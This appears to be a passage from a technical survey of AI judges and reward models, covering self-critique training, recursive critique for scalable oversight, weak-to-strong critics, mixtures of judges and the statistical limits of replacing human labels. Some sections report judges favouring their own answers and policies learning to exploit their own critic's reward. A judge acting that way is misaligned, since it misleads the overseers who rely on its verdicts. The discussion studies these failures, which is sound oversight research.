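Generative judges write critiques to guide their own scoring. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built from the open model Gemma-2-27B. It first writes the principles it will apply to a case, then criticises each answer against them and scores it from 1 to 10. For the database function, one principle might be that outside input must never run as a command.

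Writing their own principles did not consistently improve the judges' scores. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written. Gemma-2-27B improved from 59.1% to 64.0% on this set, but its score on a second set fell slightly. Both models did better on both sets when only principles that had led to the correct verdict were kept, but this filtering requires knowing the correct verdict in advance.

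The training method, self-principled critique tuning, uses known verdicts to teach the judge to write better principles:

1. The model writes principles, critiques and scores for cases with a known preference. The researchers discard judgements that reach the wrong verdict, along with cases that the model gets right every time. They fine-tune the model on the rest. For some judgements, they tell the model which answer is better and have it write the justification, though it sometimes takes shortcuts in the reasoning.
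2. The model then trains with GRPO. Its reward is 1 if it gives the best answer the highest score and −1 if it doesn't.
3. After training, the judge assesses each case up to 32 times, with the answers in shuffled order, and the system adds up the scores. A second reward model, which the researchers call a meta reward model, can first discard the judgements it considers least reliable.

"Self-principled" means that the judge writes its own principles. It doesn't grade its own answers, and its reward depends on external labels. Like other training that scores only the verdict, this can reward a poor principle when the verdict matches the label.

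A single judgement averaged 69.9% across four benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that didn't write principles, so the principles added 2.4 points. Adding up 32 judgements raised the average from 69.9% to 71.0%, and filtering them with the meta reward model raised it to 72.8%. Together, the repeated runs and filtering added 2.9 points, but they made the judge much more expensive to run.

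The comparison with a number-only reward model is less clear. Liu and colleagues trained one from the same base model on all the compatible data, and it averaged 68.6%. The number-only model beat a single DeepSeek-GRM judgement by 6.9 points on questions with checkable answers and by 3.6 on PPE Preference, a test based on people's choices. DeepSeek-GRM had the higher average largely because it led by 11.1 points on RMB, where GPT-4o supplied the preferences. The scores don't show whether written criticism made the judge more accurate there or made its verdicts more like another language model's.

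### A model that grades its own answers

Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, grades its own answers during training. In its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot calls the method a self-critique rubric reward. A rubric is a written list of criteria. Before reinforcement learning begins, Moonshot trains the model on preference data so that it can act as a critic. The model then writes several answers to an open-ended request, and the critic compares them in pairs against the rubrics. Some rubrics describe general qualities such as clarity, some are meant to prevent known ways of exploiting the reward, and some are written by human annotators for particular kinds of request. The resulting ranking determines the answers' rewards.

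Without outside correction, the model could learn to produce whatever its own critic already rates highly. Moonshot therefore keeps training the critic on the model's answers to tasks that a program can check, which exposes cases where the critic rates a wrong solution above a right one. Moonshot expects the critic to apply what it learns to requests with no checkable answer, and to keep up with the model as its answers change.

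It's uncertain how much training on tasks with checkable answers helps a judge with more subjective ones. When Sun and colleagues trained a judge only on mathematics, its accuracy on human preferences fell. Kimi K2's critic starts from preference data, so it may avoid that problem, but a program that checks sums gives it no direct information about tact or judgement. Moonshot also acknowledges that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous.

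### Criticism of criticism

If checking a criticism is easier than finding a fault, checking a criticism of that criticism might be easier still. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions. At the first level, a critic reads two answers with their reasoning and chooses a final answer. At the second level, someone reads those answers and two first-level critiques, then also chooses a final answer. The third level adds two second-level critiques.

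The researchers recruited 32 graduates, who did all the levels themselves in the first experiment. In the second, the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B produced the answers and lower-level critiques, and a person did only the last step. The table gives the person's accuracy, with the average time for their step in brackets.

| Lower levels by; test | Person answers alone | Judges two answers | Judges two critiques | Judges two critiques of critiques |
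|---|---|---|---|---|
| People; English | 49.1% (18.4 min) | 58.1% (17.0 min) | 60.9% (15.8 min) | 67.2% (14.2 min) |
| People; mathematics | 66.3% (14.6 min) | 82.5% (14.6 min) | 90.6% (15.5 min) | 93.8% (14.1 min) |
| Qwen 7B; harder mathematics | 43.8% (23.2 min) | 53.1% (22.9 min) | 56.3% (23.9 min) | 54.7% (16.6 min) |
| Qwen 72B; harder mathematics | 43.8% (23.2 min) | 68.8% (25.4 min) | 70.3% (21.3 min) | 65.6% (22.9 min) |
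| Qwen 7B; harder English | 34.4% (22.4 min) | 59.4% (17.6 min) | 67.2% (18.1 min) | 64.1% (16.5 min) |
| Qwen 72B; harder English | 34.4% (22.4 min) | 67.2% (16.6 min) | 64.1% (15.5 min) | 71.9% (16.9 min) |

The all-human results look strong, but each higher level includes work by more people. On the English test, one third-level judgement took about 117 minutes of human work because it relied on two answers, two critiques and two critiques of critiques. Wen and colleagues therefore compared critiques of critiques with a majority vote among first-level critics, using roughly equal effort. Critiques of critiques did better by an average of about 1.6 points over five tests, or one question on a test of 64, but had no advantage on one of the tests. Using more first-level critics achieved much of the apparent gain from a second level.

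When a model does the lower levels, the times in the table are the only human time needed. People did much better when judging two model answers than when working alone. Adding the model's critiques of those answers improved their accuracy by 1.6 to 7.8 points in three of the four settings and reduced it in the fourth. The third level was worse than the second in three settings. Time did not fall consistently either, so these results are better evidence for one round of model criticism than for a long chain.

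Models mostly failed to improve on their initial answers when they did every level of critique themselves. They made some gains on questions selected because the model usually got them wrong. For example, Qwen2.5-14B rose from 31.7% to 35.9% on hard mathematics questions by the third level, while gains on science questions were only about two points. Selecting questions on which the first answers did badly can itself make later attempts look better.

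### Weak critics for stronger models

Self-critique assumes that a model can judge its own work, while human oversight increasingly requires a weaker judge to help a stronger system. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied weaker judges using pairs of small models. In one pair, a 14-billion-parameter model, Phi-4, answered a question, a related 3.8-billion-parameter model criticised the answer, and Phi-4 revised it. The critic could help without knowing the right answer, for instance by pointing out that Phi-4 had missed a condition.

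On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. The gain on the science questions was larger when the model had 16 attempts at each one, with the share of questions that got at least one right answer rising from 83.8% to 90.4%. However, a developer needs some way to identify the right attempt to benefit from that gain.

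Some of this improvement may have come from giving the model a second try rather than from the critique. In one test, Jin and colleagues looked for a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused it for every attempt. On GPQA, this eliminated the gain over 16 attempts. On IFEval, the model still scored 88.0% with these critiques, compared with 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 77.8% without revision, so most of the gain there didn't depend on having a good critique for each answer. *Reward Engine* (2026) cites work by Stechly and colleagues showing that asking a model again can account for gains attributed to critique. Saunders and colleagues had also found that generating several direct revisions and choosing the best seemed to work better than using critiques with a similar amount of computation.

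Jin and colleagues then used the critiques for training, in a method called on-policy critique distillation. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, the weak model criticises them, and the strong model revises them. The method keeps a critique only if it is relevant and useful and the revised answer is correct. The strong model then learns from its own critique-guided predictions. Hong and colleagues' self-distillation works the same way, but uses a human's stated reason instead of a weak model's critique. Each new round starts with new answers from the updated strong model, so the weak model criticises its current mistakes.

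Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in the sixth of ten rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the last. That peak was a gain of about five questions, and a developer would need separate test data to know when to stop. The filter is a bigger obstacle to using the method for oversight, because it depends on knowing whether the revised answer is correct, and overseers most need help when nobody can easily tell.

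### Blind spots and self-preference

A critic that shares weights or training data with the policy may also share its mistakes. Wen and colleagues measured how often a model reached the right answer after reading two answers from the previous stage. When both were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly in 1.1% of cases and Gemma-2-9B in 13.6%. When one was right and the other wrong, they answered correctly in 55.5% and 42.3% of cases. These results show that a second look by the same model rarely corrects a mistake that both answers contain. Some questions were probably too hard for these models, so shared blind spots may not explain every failure.

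The researchers' experiments with human judges provide little evidence about the worst cases, because they removed questions that the model always got wrong. Self-critique would be most likely to fail on those questions, which are also where a person would most need an independent source of criticism.

Judges can also show self-preference, rating their own answers more highly than they deserve. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish a general bias. For *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng fine-tuned models to recognise their own summaries. The better a model became at recognising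 them, the more it preferred them, which suggests that familiar style affects the verdict.

A model can also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate this explanation from bias. Much of the self-preference in capable models was justified, but when these models were wrong, they favoured their own wrong answers more strongly than weaker models did. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful bias. These results support Moonshot's decision to train its critic on checkable tasks, where it cannot keep being rewarded for preferring a familiar mistake. Bias on matters of taste remains largely unmeasured.

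Using a different model as the critic removes the most direct form of self-preference, although different models can still make the same errors. Developers can also test the critic on known faults, as OpenAI did with inserted bugs. *Reward Engine* likewise tests the reward itself against counterexamples before using it, checks each repair against earlier cases, and then keeps the reward fixed during use.

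*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) updates a judge's rubric as an agent's mistakes change. A model receives reports of failed and successful runs and a list of failures that the existing criteria missed, then proposes new criteria, starting with those failures. Each new criterion has to distinguish the failed runs from the successful ones. In the coding example, the model could add a check for raw user input after an attack on the database, but only if someone had recorded the attack as a failure.

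## How do ensembles and mixtures of experts combine verdicts?

A second model can catch faults that a model misses in its own work, and five or ten models might catch even more. But a training algorithm needs a single reward and an application needs a single decision, so a developer who uses several models needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one.

One family of rules comes from the mixture of experts, a term with two meanings. Engineers mostly use it for a single language model in which some layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router activates only one or two of them at a time. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, notes that this gives the model many more parameters with almost no extra computation. The experts only pass numbers to the next layer, so a judge built from such a model still produces one verdict.

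In a mixture of judges, each judge scores the answer, and a gating network sets how much each score counts. The judges may be separate models, or they may share most of their parameters. For example, *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches four scoring modules to one shared network to score robot movements. Sharing parameters reduces the computation needed for each extra judge, but it probably increases the chance that the judges make the same mistakes.

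### Votes, averages and worst cases

Suppose three judges score the two database functions from the coding example. Each judge rates one quality from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Safe function | Unsafe function |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Clarity | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The unsafe function wins a majority vote by two to one. It also has the higher average, 0.73 against 0.70.

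The vote gives the wrong result because each judge assesses a different quality. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Quirke and colleagues cite in favour of using many judges, applies to jurors who all answer the same question. If three judges each pick the better function 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. But a correctness judge and a clarity judge can each be right about their own quality and still outvote the security judge. Majority voting therefore suits generalist judges better than specialist ones.

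A more cautious rule takes the lowest score. The safe function then gets 0.4 and the unsafe one 0.3, so the safe one wins. The unanimous committee in *Vibe Coding on Trial* applies the same idea to yes-or-no verdicts. The drawback is that this rule treats every quality as equally serious. If the clarity judge had given the safe function 0.2, the unsafe one would have won. Each extra judge also adds another chance of a false alarm. One compromise, which Quan uses as a baseline, subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

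score = average − λ × variance of the judges' scores

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, the safe function scores 0.65 and the unsafe one 0.64.

A learned aggregator replaces these fixed rules with a function fitted to examples. It can learn that security usually matters more than clarity, or that a very low security score should count heavily regardless of the other scores. However, the right balance often depends on what the user asked for, and a simple aggregator that receives only the judges' scores has no direct information about the request.

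### Weights that depend on the prompt

A gating network, or gate, chooses new weights for each prompt. The combined score is

R(x, y) = Σ_k w_k(x) × r_k(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, r_k is the score from judge k, and w_k is that judge's weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so giving one judge more influence means giving the others less.

A gate might weight security at 0.6, correctness at 0.3 and clarity at 0.1 for the request to write the database function. The safe function then scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.82.

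Now suppose a beginner asks what a database query is. One answer is dry but contains a secure example. The other is much easier to follow, but its simplified example would be unsafe in real software. If the three judges give these answers the same scores they gave the two functions, a different set of weights reverses the result.

| Prompt | Security weight | Correctness weight | Clarity weight | Answer with secure code | Answer with insecure code |
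|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the function | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Explain a query to a beginner | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

If the beginner pastes the example into a live website, the low weight on security was a mistake. A gate can make a good specialist useless by giving it too little weight when its speciality matters.

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) freeze the judges and train only the gate, using the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of answers with a known preference, so nobody has to label the correct weights. When the labeller prefers the safe function, training moves weight towards the judge whose scores favour it most, which here is the security judge. Their gate reads only the prompt, so it applies the same weights to every answer to that prompt.

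Even with good weights, a sum lets one quality make up for another, so enough clarity can offset a security flaw. A developer can prevent this by treating a verdict as a constraint, for example by withholding the reward from any answer that fails the security check. In *The Perfect Blend* (2025), Xu and colleagues at Meta use a design of this type, which they call a "mixture of judges", to constrain the policy during RLHF rather than average the judges' scores.

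### Where specialist judges get their labels

An ordinary preference label records which answer a person chose, but training a security judge requires information about which answer is more secure. Developers have found several ways to get this information, some of which require more human work than others.

DMoERM (double-layer mixture-of-experts reward model) first sends each conversation to one of five groups of judges, which cover text creation, roleplay, factual questions, subjective questions and chitchat. Each judge in the group then scores one capability. Roleplay has six capabilities, including empathy and richness of content. Quan obtained the capability labels from another model. The judges in a group share one base model, and each adds a small set of its own weights.

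Quan separated the tasks because training on a mixture seemed to reduce accuracy. A judge trained only on roleplay ranked 56.7% of roleplay pairs correctly, compared with 52.0% for one trained on roleplay, chitchat and text creation together. Mixed training also lowered accuracy on the other two tasks. However, all these judges did only a little better than chance, and the final system used a model with 1.8 billion parameters. A larger judge might handle several tasks without this interference.

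The human data consisted of 21,680 items, over 98% of them in Chinese, in which annotators had ranked several responses to the same conversation. Two people worked on each item and settled their differences by discussion. Before that, they agreed 74% of the time. Training then had three stages:

1. Quan used 60% of a task's human rankings to train a base judge for that task.
2. Ernie Bot, a commercial model from the Chinese company Baidu, compared the responses on each capability. It saw every pair in both orders, and Quan kept only the pairs on which its verdict stayed the same. These labels trained the capability judges.
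3. A small network learned to combine the capability judges, using the other 40% of the human rankings. It reads their internal representations instead of their final scores, so it can pick up relationships that a weighted sum would miss.

On roleplay, accuracy rose from 56% after the first stage to a peak of 68% after the last. The last stage also used human rankings that the first did not, so the capability judges may not account for all 12 points. A fairer comparison is with a single reward model and three ordinary ensembles trained on the same human rankings. Quan reports an improvement of 6 to 8 points over these alternatives and prompted GPT-4. But DMoERM also used Ernie Bot's labels, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of those labels from that of the mixture.

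Those labels cost about $3,000, and Quan estimates that labels from ChatGPT would have cost ten times as much. Training one group of judges took about 80 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, roughly eight times as long as training an ordinary reward model of the same size. At that rate, training all five groups would take about 400 hours.

Human labels for individual capabilities might have been affordable if Quan had planned for them from the start. In a small test with 200 pairs of responses, some annotators rated five capabilities before giving their overall preference. This slowed them down by only about 10%, because they spent most of their time reading, and raised their agreement on the overall preference by 5 points.

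Wang and colleagues used existing ratings to train their judge, ArmoRM, on 19 named objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The ratings came from eight datasets in which each answer has a separate score for each quality. These scores contain information that is lost in comparisons, where a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 gets the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

ArmoRM takes little compute to train because its underlying language model, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, stays frozen. One added layer produces the 19 scores and can be trained on a CPU. The researchers trained the gate, a small network, on ten preference datasets with a single GPU.

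Most of the 19 objectives gave higher scores to longer answers, and since the gate can't use negative weights, any mixture of them would have favoured length too. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective, choosing the multiple so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity. This method required them to know about the bias and have a score for it, so it could not have removed an unknown bias.

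On RewardBench, a 2024 test of reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0. A conventional reward model of the same size scored 83.6, and one with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, prompted to judge without further training, scored 84.2 and 83.3. ArmoRM scored about 11 points higher than the conventional model of its size on both difficult chat and reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on ordinary chat. The comparison doesn't include a version of ArmoRM with fixed weights, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gate.

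From these scores, Wang and colleagues concluded that ArmoRM could be a cheaper replacement for GPT-4 in many annotation jobs. A model with 8 billion parameters is very likely cheaper to run, but they measured accuracy on a benchmark, not the cost of any annotation job. Both GPT-4 models are now old, so the conclusion is best read as one about 2024.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, object that detailed ratings are expensive, cover only a few predefined qualities and often come from language models. Their method looks for the specialists in ordinary comparisons. It assumes that the labels come from several hidden groups with different preferences, and gives each group its own scoring head on a shared model:

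P(A preferred to B) = Σ_k w_k(x) × sigmoid(r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B))

This sum mixes the groups' probabilities of choosing A, whereas ArmoRM's gate mixes scores. The difference matters in the earlier example of 100 labellers, where the majority's preference for style outweighed the 27 who noticed a serious fault. With two heads, one can learn to reward style and the other security, provided the same split appears across many comparisons. Shen and colleagues prove that when groups differ in this way, a single Bradley-Terry model has some error that making it larger cannot remove.

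In a second stage, the gate learns which head suits which user from extra context, such as an instruction about what the user cares about, and a small number of labelled choices. An update multiplies each head's weight by a factor that grows with the probability the head assigned to the user's actual choice. If two heads start with equal weights and assigned probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to that choice, one update at the simplest setting changes their target weights to 2/3 and 1/3.

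Shen and colleagues report that their complete system matches fully supervised methods, but their training data made the hidden groups easier to find. For two of the three datasets, they turned ratings of named qualities into separate comparisons for each quality, left out pairs on which all the qualities agreed, and mixed the rest. Real annotators don't divide into such clear groups. The heads found this way are also unlabeled, so a developer who needs a security judge would have to work out whether any of them judges security.

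PrefMoE tests real disagreement more closely, because many of its labels came from a crowd of annotators who compared robot movements. Robots trained with its four-part reward had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks, although no method was best on every task. Yuan and colleagues had to add a penalty to stop the gate from relying on only a few modules, and Shen and colleagues use a similar penalty.

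### Do learned weights beat a plain average?

Combining judges by a learned rule usually beats a naive average, but by less when the average is rescaled to the range of the target scores. In the hackathon project by Faustino and his teammates, the learned combination explained more than twice as much of the variation in simulated preferences as the plain average. In the later paper, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, the learned combination explained 58% of the variation, a simple linear fit 54%, and a rescaled average 50%. The best single judge explained 35%, so using several judges mattered more than how they were combined. The two studies also differed in other ways, including the number of simulated raters, which rose from eight to fourteen.

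Some of the remaining error came from the targets, because the team had picked one of the fourteen invented raters at random for each answer, and these ranged from a child to a chief executive. When the target was the average of all fourteen, the learned combination explained about 69% of the variation with the same judges. A developer who sees a low score for a panel of judges should therefore check how much the raters disagree before adding more judges.

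The learned combination was less affected by faulty judges than the plain average was. When the team distorted the judges' scores, for instance by making them too harsh, the plain average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while the learned versions stayed fairly stable. The learned versions were more vulnerable to faulty training labels. Random noise in the labels did limited damage, but when half the simulated raters avoided extreme scores, the share of variation explained fell below 40%.

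The harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least to the result. This makes sense if few of the answers were harmful, since a judge that gives almost everything the same score can't help much in predicting preferences. But a developer who removed it to save money would lose the only judge dedicated to rare, serious failures. The same could happen with a security judge if most of the code in the dataset is safe.

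All of those targets were simulated, but *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) used human scores for summaries, conversations, reasoning, helpfulness and translations. It prompted six unmodified open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters each, to score answers, and trained only the small combining network, including its gate, on the human scores.

JudgeMoE's gate receives each judge's probability for every possible score, as well as its final score. A judge that assigns 50% each to scores of 1 and 3 has the same average as one that assigns 100% to 2, but the two provide very different evidence. Because these probabilities depend on the answer as well as the prompt, the gate can weight the judges differently for two answers to the same prompt.

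The system then raises each judge's probabilities to a power that increases with the judge's weight, and multiplies the results instead of adding them. Suppose two judges with equal weights can only call a function good or bad. One gives "good" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.01. Their ordinary average is 0.46, but their weighted product, after rescaling, is 0.23. Multiplying rewards agreement, but one weak and overconfident judge can badly distort the combined verdict.

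Liu and colleagues measured how closely each method's ranking of the answers matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Over ten test conditions, JudgeMoE averaged 0.383 and equal weights 0.304. The best single judge in each condition averaged 0.341, and so did a set of fixed weights that allowed for correlated errors. JudgeMoE's lead over equal weights was statistically significant, but its leads over the other two were not.

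With six more conditions, JudgeMoE's average lead over the best single judge was 0.039 and became significant. This comparison is demanding because a developer wouldn't know in advance which judge would be best in each condition. JudgeMoE's lead over the fixed weights was only 0.025 and remained insignificant, and it was ahead in nine of the sixteen conditions. Many of these conditions use the same answers with a different scoring scale, so they amount to fewer than sixteen independent tests. The results favour learned weights over equal ones, but they give little reason to think the weights need to change from one answer to the next.

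Translation was the clearest failure. On a five-point scale, the full system scored 0.038, while its best single judge scored 0.141. The researchers found that one weak judge was lowering the combined score. When they kept only two judges and retrained the gate, the score rose to 0.165.

Adding a good judge to a pool could also lower the pool's score. COMET, a specialised program for rating translations, scored 0.433 on its own. A gated pool of three language models scored 0.247, which fell to 0.162 when COMET was added. In two other tests, on summaries and on helpfulness, adding a specialist brought small gains. Quirke and colleagues' proposal depends on specialists being useful in combination, and the COMET result shows that a developer can't assume a specialist will help a pool because it does well alone. Using COMET by itself was the best option here, but the researchers could identify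 it only because they had human labels to test it on.

### Do the judges err independently?

Averaging reduces errors only to the extent that the judges make different ones. To see how much, suppose each of k judges has an error with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of their average adds up k terms of σ², one for each judge, and k(k − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of judges. Dividing by k² gives

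variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

If n judges were fully independent, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent judges that would do as well:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With eight judges and a correlation of 0.5, this is 8 / 4.5, or about 1.8 votes. Adding more judges at that correlation never raises the total above 1/ρ, or two votes.

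Liu and colleagues measured the correlations between their judges' errors. The last column of this table applies the formula to their averages.

| Judges | Number | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different models, ten conditions | 6 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| Three selected models, ten conditions | 3 | 0.71 | 1.2 |
| Six different models, conversations on a ten-point scale | 6 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
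| Six different models, translations on a ten-point scale | 6 | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| Two models with one prompt each | 2 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| The same two models with three prompts each | 6 | 0.85 | 1.1 |

By this measure, six models were no better than three. With 1.2 effective votes, averaging the judges' verdicts makes the typical error only about 10% smaller than one judge's. The six models came from four families and different companies, so using several suppliers didn't make the judges independent.

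Giving the same model several prompts worked even less well. When the researchers added four differently prompted versions of the same two models, the effective number of votes barely changed, and JudgeMoE's average score fell from 0.405 to 0.388. Some of the new prompts produced weaker judges, which may have contributed to the fall. Still, a developer who runs one model with ten prompts may pay for ten verdicts and get little more information than one verdict would provide.

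These correlations probably overstate how much the judges' own faults overlap. Error is measured as the difference between a judge's score and a human's score for the same answer, so an eccentric human score makes every judge appear to make the same error. Averaging over several human raters would reduce this effect. The formula also assumes that all judges are equally accurate and have equal weight. A gate can do better by giving more weight to judges that are more accurate or whose errors differ from the rest.

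The correlation between judges' errors also may not reveal a shared bias, such as every judge scoring long answers half a point too high, because correlation measures how errors vary around their average. Adding more judges with the same bias would not remove the extra half point.

### Eight untrained judges against one trained judge

A shared bias appears in *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. The researchers took 258 conversations and put the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared two versions at a time on six questions, such as which read more naturally and which they preferred overall, and could declare a tie. The researchers marked the advertisement as sponsored in half of the comparisons and collected 18,576 human judgements in total.

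They then asked eight general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, to predict the human choices. They also used DPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the human comparisons. The table shows how often each approach matched the human choice on conversations outside the training set.

| Judge | Marked as sponsored | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
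| Best of the eight general models | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of all eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The vote of eight did no better than the best single model. The small judge ranked last before training and first afterwards, when its lead over the vote was statistically significant in both conditions.

The eight models gave the same verdict only about 65% of the time. Their average agreement after allowing for chance was about 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This measures how often their verdicts match, not how correlated their errors are, so it can't be used in the formula for effective votes. Some of their disagreement was evidently noise, since on average the models gave inconsistent verdicts in 31% of cases when the two versions swapped places.

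Voting can cancel some of that noise, but it can't correct a preference that most of the models share. When the advertisement had no label, people liked it best late in the answer, but seven of the eight models preferred it after the answer, with or without a label. Training on human comparisons gave the small judge information about people's preferences that the general models lacked.

Part of the small judge's advantage came from learning when people call a tie. Without the sponsorship label, it correctly identified 53% of the ties, while GPT-5.4 identified 3%. When people preferred one version, GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate than the small judge, whichever version they chose. The general models had instructions to choose a tie when the difference was small or unclear, but no examples of what these annotators considered a tie. A few labelled examples in the prompt might have narrowed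 the gap.

The comparison was also unequal, because only the small judge was trained on the human labels. Ai and colleagues did not use those labels to train a gate or an aggregator over the eight models, and did not combine each model's verdicts on both orders before the vote. Their result shows that a simple vote among strong models can be a poor substitute for human labels on a question of taste. It is much weaker evidence on whether eight models would find more security holes than one, since any of them could point out a hole and a person or a program could then check it.

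The trained judge also had the advantage of familiar test material, because its training and test conversations came from the same collection and had advertisements placed by the same procedure. It still disagreed with the human choice in almost half of all cases, but it needed human comparisons from only about 200 conversations to outperform all eight general models.

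## How many human labels can a judge replace?

In the advertising study, training on human comparisons from about 200 conversations made a small judge outperform eight untrained ones. How many human labels a judge can replace depends on what the labels are for. A developer may want to measure how good the coding assistant is by estimating a single number, such as the share of its answers that are safe and correct. Or the developer may want to train the assistant, which requires a judge whose scores lead it to give better answers. For training, researchers report matching the results of fully human labelling with a tenth of the human labels or fewer. For measurement, a mathematical result limits the saving to half the human labels when the judge is no better than the model it assesses.

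### Correcting a judge with a few labels

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of 50,000 answers from the coding assistant. The judge may accept too many, so people check another 500 answers, chosen at random, that the judge has also scored. The judge accepts 91% of these and people accept 83%, so the judge's acceptance rate is about 8 points too high. The corrected estimate for the 50,000 answers is 90 − 8 = 82%.

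This method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, study what it can achieve with AI judges. In general form:

estimate = average judge score on unlabelled cases + average of (human score − judge score) on labelled cases

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of the same kind of case. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise instead. With N unlabelled cases and n labelled ones,

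variance = Var(judge score) / N + Var(human score − judge score) / n

More judge calls shrink the first term, but only more human labels shrink the second. If the judge's scores have little to do with the human ones, the second term can even exceed the variance of a plain average of the human labels. The remedy is to mix the corrected estimate with that plain average, giving the judge less weight when it is less informative. With the best weight and unlimited free judge calls, the variance falls to (1 − ρ²) times that of the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. Each label then does the work of

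1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. At ρ = 0.6, ρ² is 0.36, so 640 labels do the work of 1,000. At 0.3 the developer still needs 910, and at 0.9 only 190.

A developer doesn't need an enormous number of judge calls. With ten unlabelled cases for every labelled one, a developer with ρ = 0.6 needs about 673 labels instead of 640. Having few labels is a bigger problem, because the developer has to estimate the best weight from those same labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which estimating the weight this way added substantial uncertainty.

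### High agreement, low value

Developers usually report how often a judge agrees with people rather than how well its verdicts correlate with theirs. Dorner and colleagues prove that high agreement doesn't guarantee that the judge has a small bias or saves any human labels. Suppose people accept 90% of the assistant's answers, and a judge accepts 90% at random without reading them. The two agree in 82% of cases, and the judge's average is exactly right, but the correlation is zero, so the judge saves no human labels. The developer also can't rely on the judge's average alone, because the judge's bias may be different for the next model.

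A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time, roughly the rate language-model judges reached on the chatbot test MT-Bench, could score a model up to 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it could reverse the order of two models whose true scores are almost 30 points apart. To rank models two points apart with no further assumptions, it would need 99% agreement on each model.

In an extreme case, a judge ranks models on yes-or-no questions in exactly the wrong order. This happens when every model is right wherever the judge is right, and on some other questions too. The judge is wrong on those other questions, so it marks the models' correct answers as mistakes, and the models with more correct answers get lower scores.

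### The factor-of-two limit

That problem is most likely with a new model that is better than any available judge. For this situation, Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it gives. The basic theorem has four assumptions:

- The true score and the judge's verdict are both yes or no.
- The labelled cases are a random sample.
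- The method gives an unbiased estimate and uses only the scores, without modelling how they depend on the content of each case.
- The judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it assesses.

The first part of the proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no other method meeting these conditions can beat optimally weighted prediction-powered inference. The saving therefore depends only on ρ. The second part shows that ρ² can't exceed one half.

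For example, suppose the coding assistant gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes in grading them. In the best case for the developer, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers, and its mistakes are rejections of 100 right ones. Even then, half of its rejections are false alarms. ρ² is 0.44, so the developer needs 556 labels instead of 1,000.

Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities, though here they prove it only for prediction-powered inference. Let b be the share of answers the model gets right, and suppose the judge is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are right. Then

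ρ² = 1 − (judge's mean squared error) / (b(1 − b))

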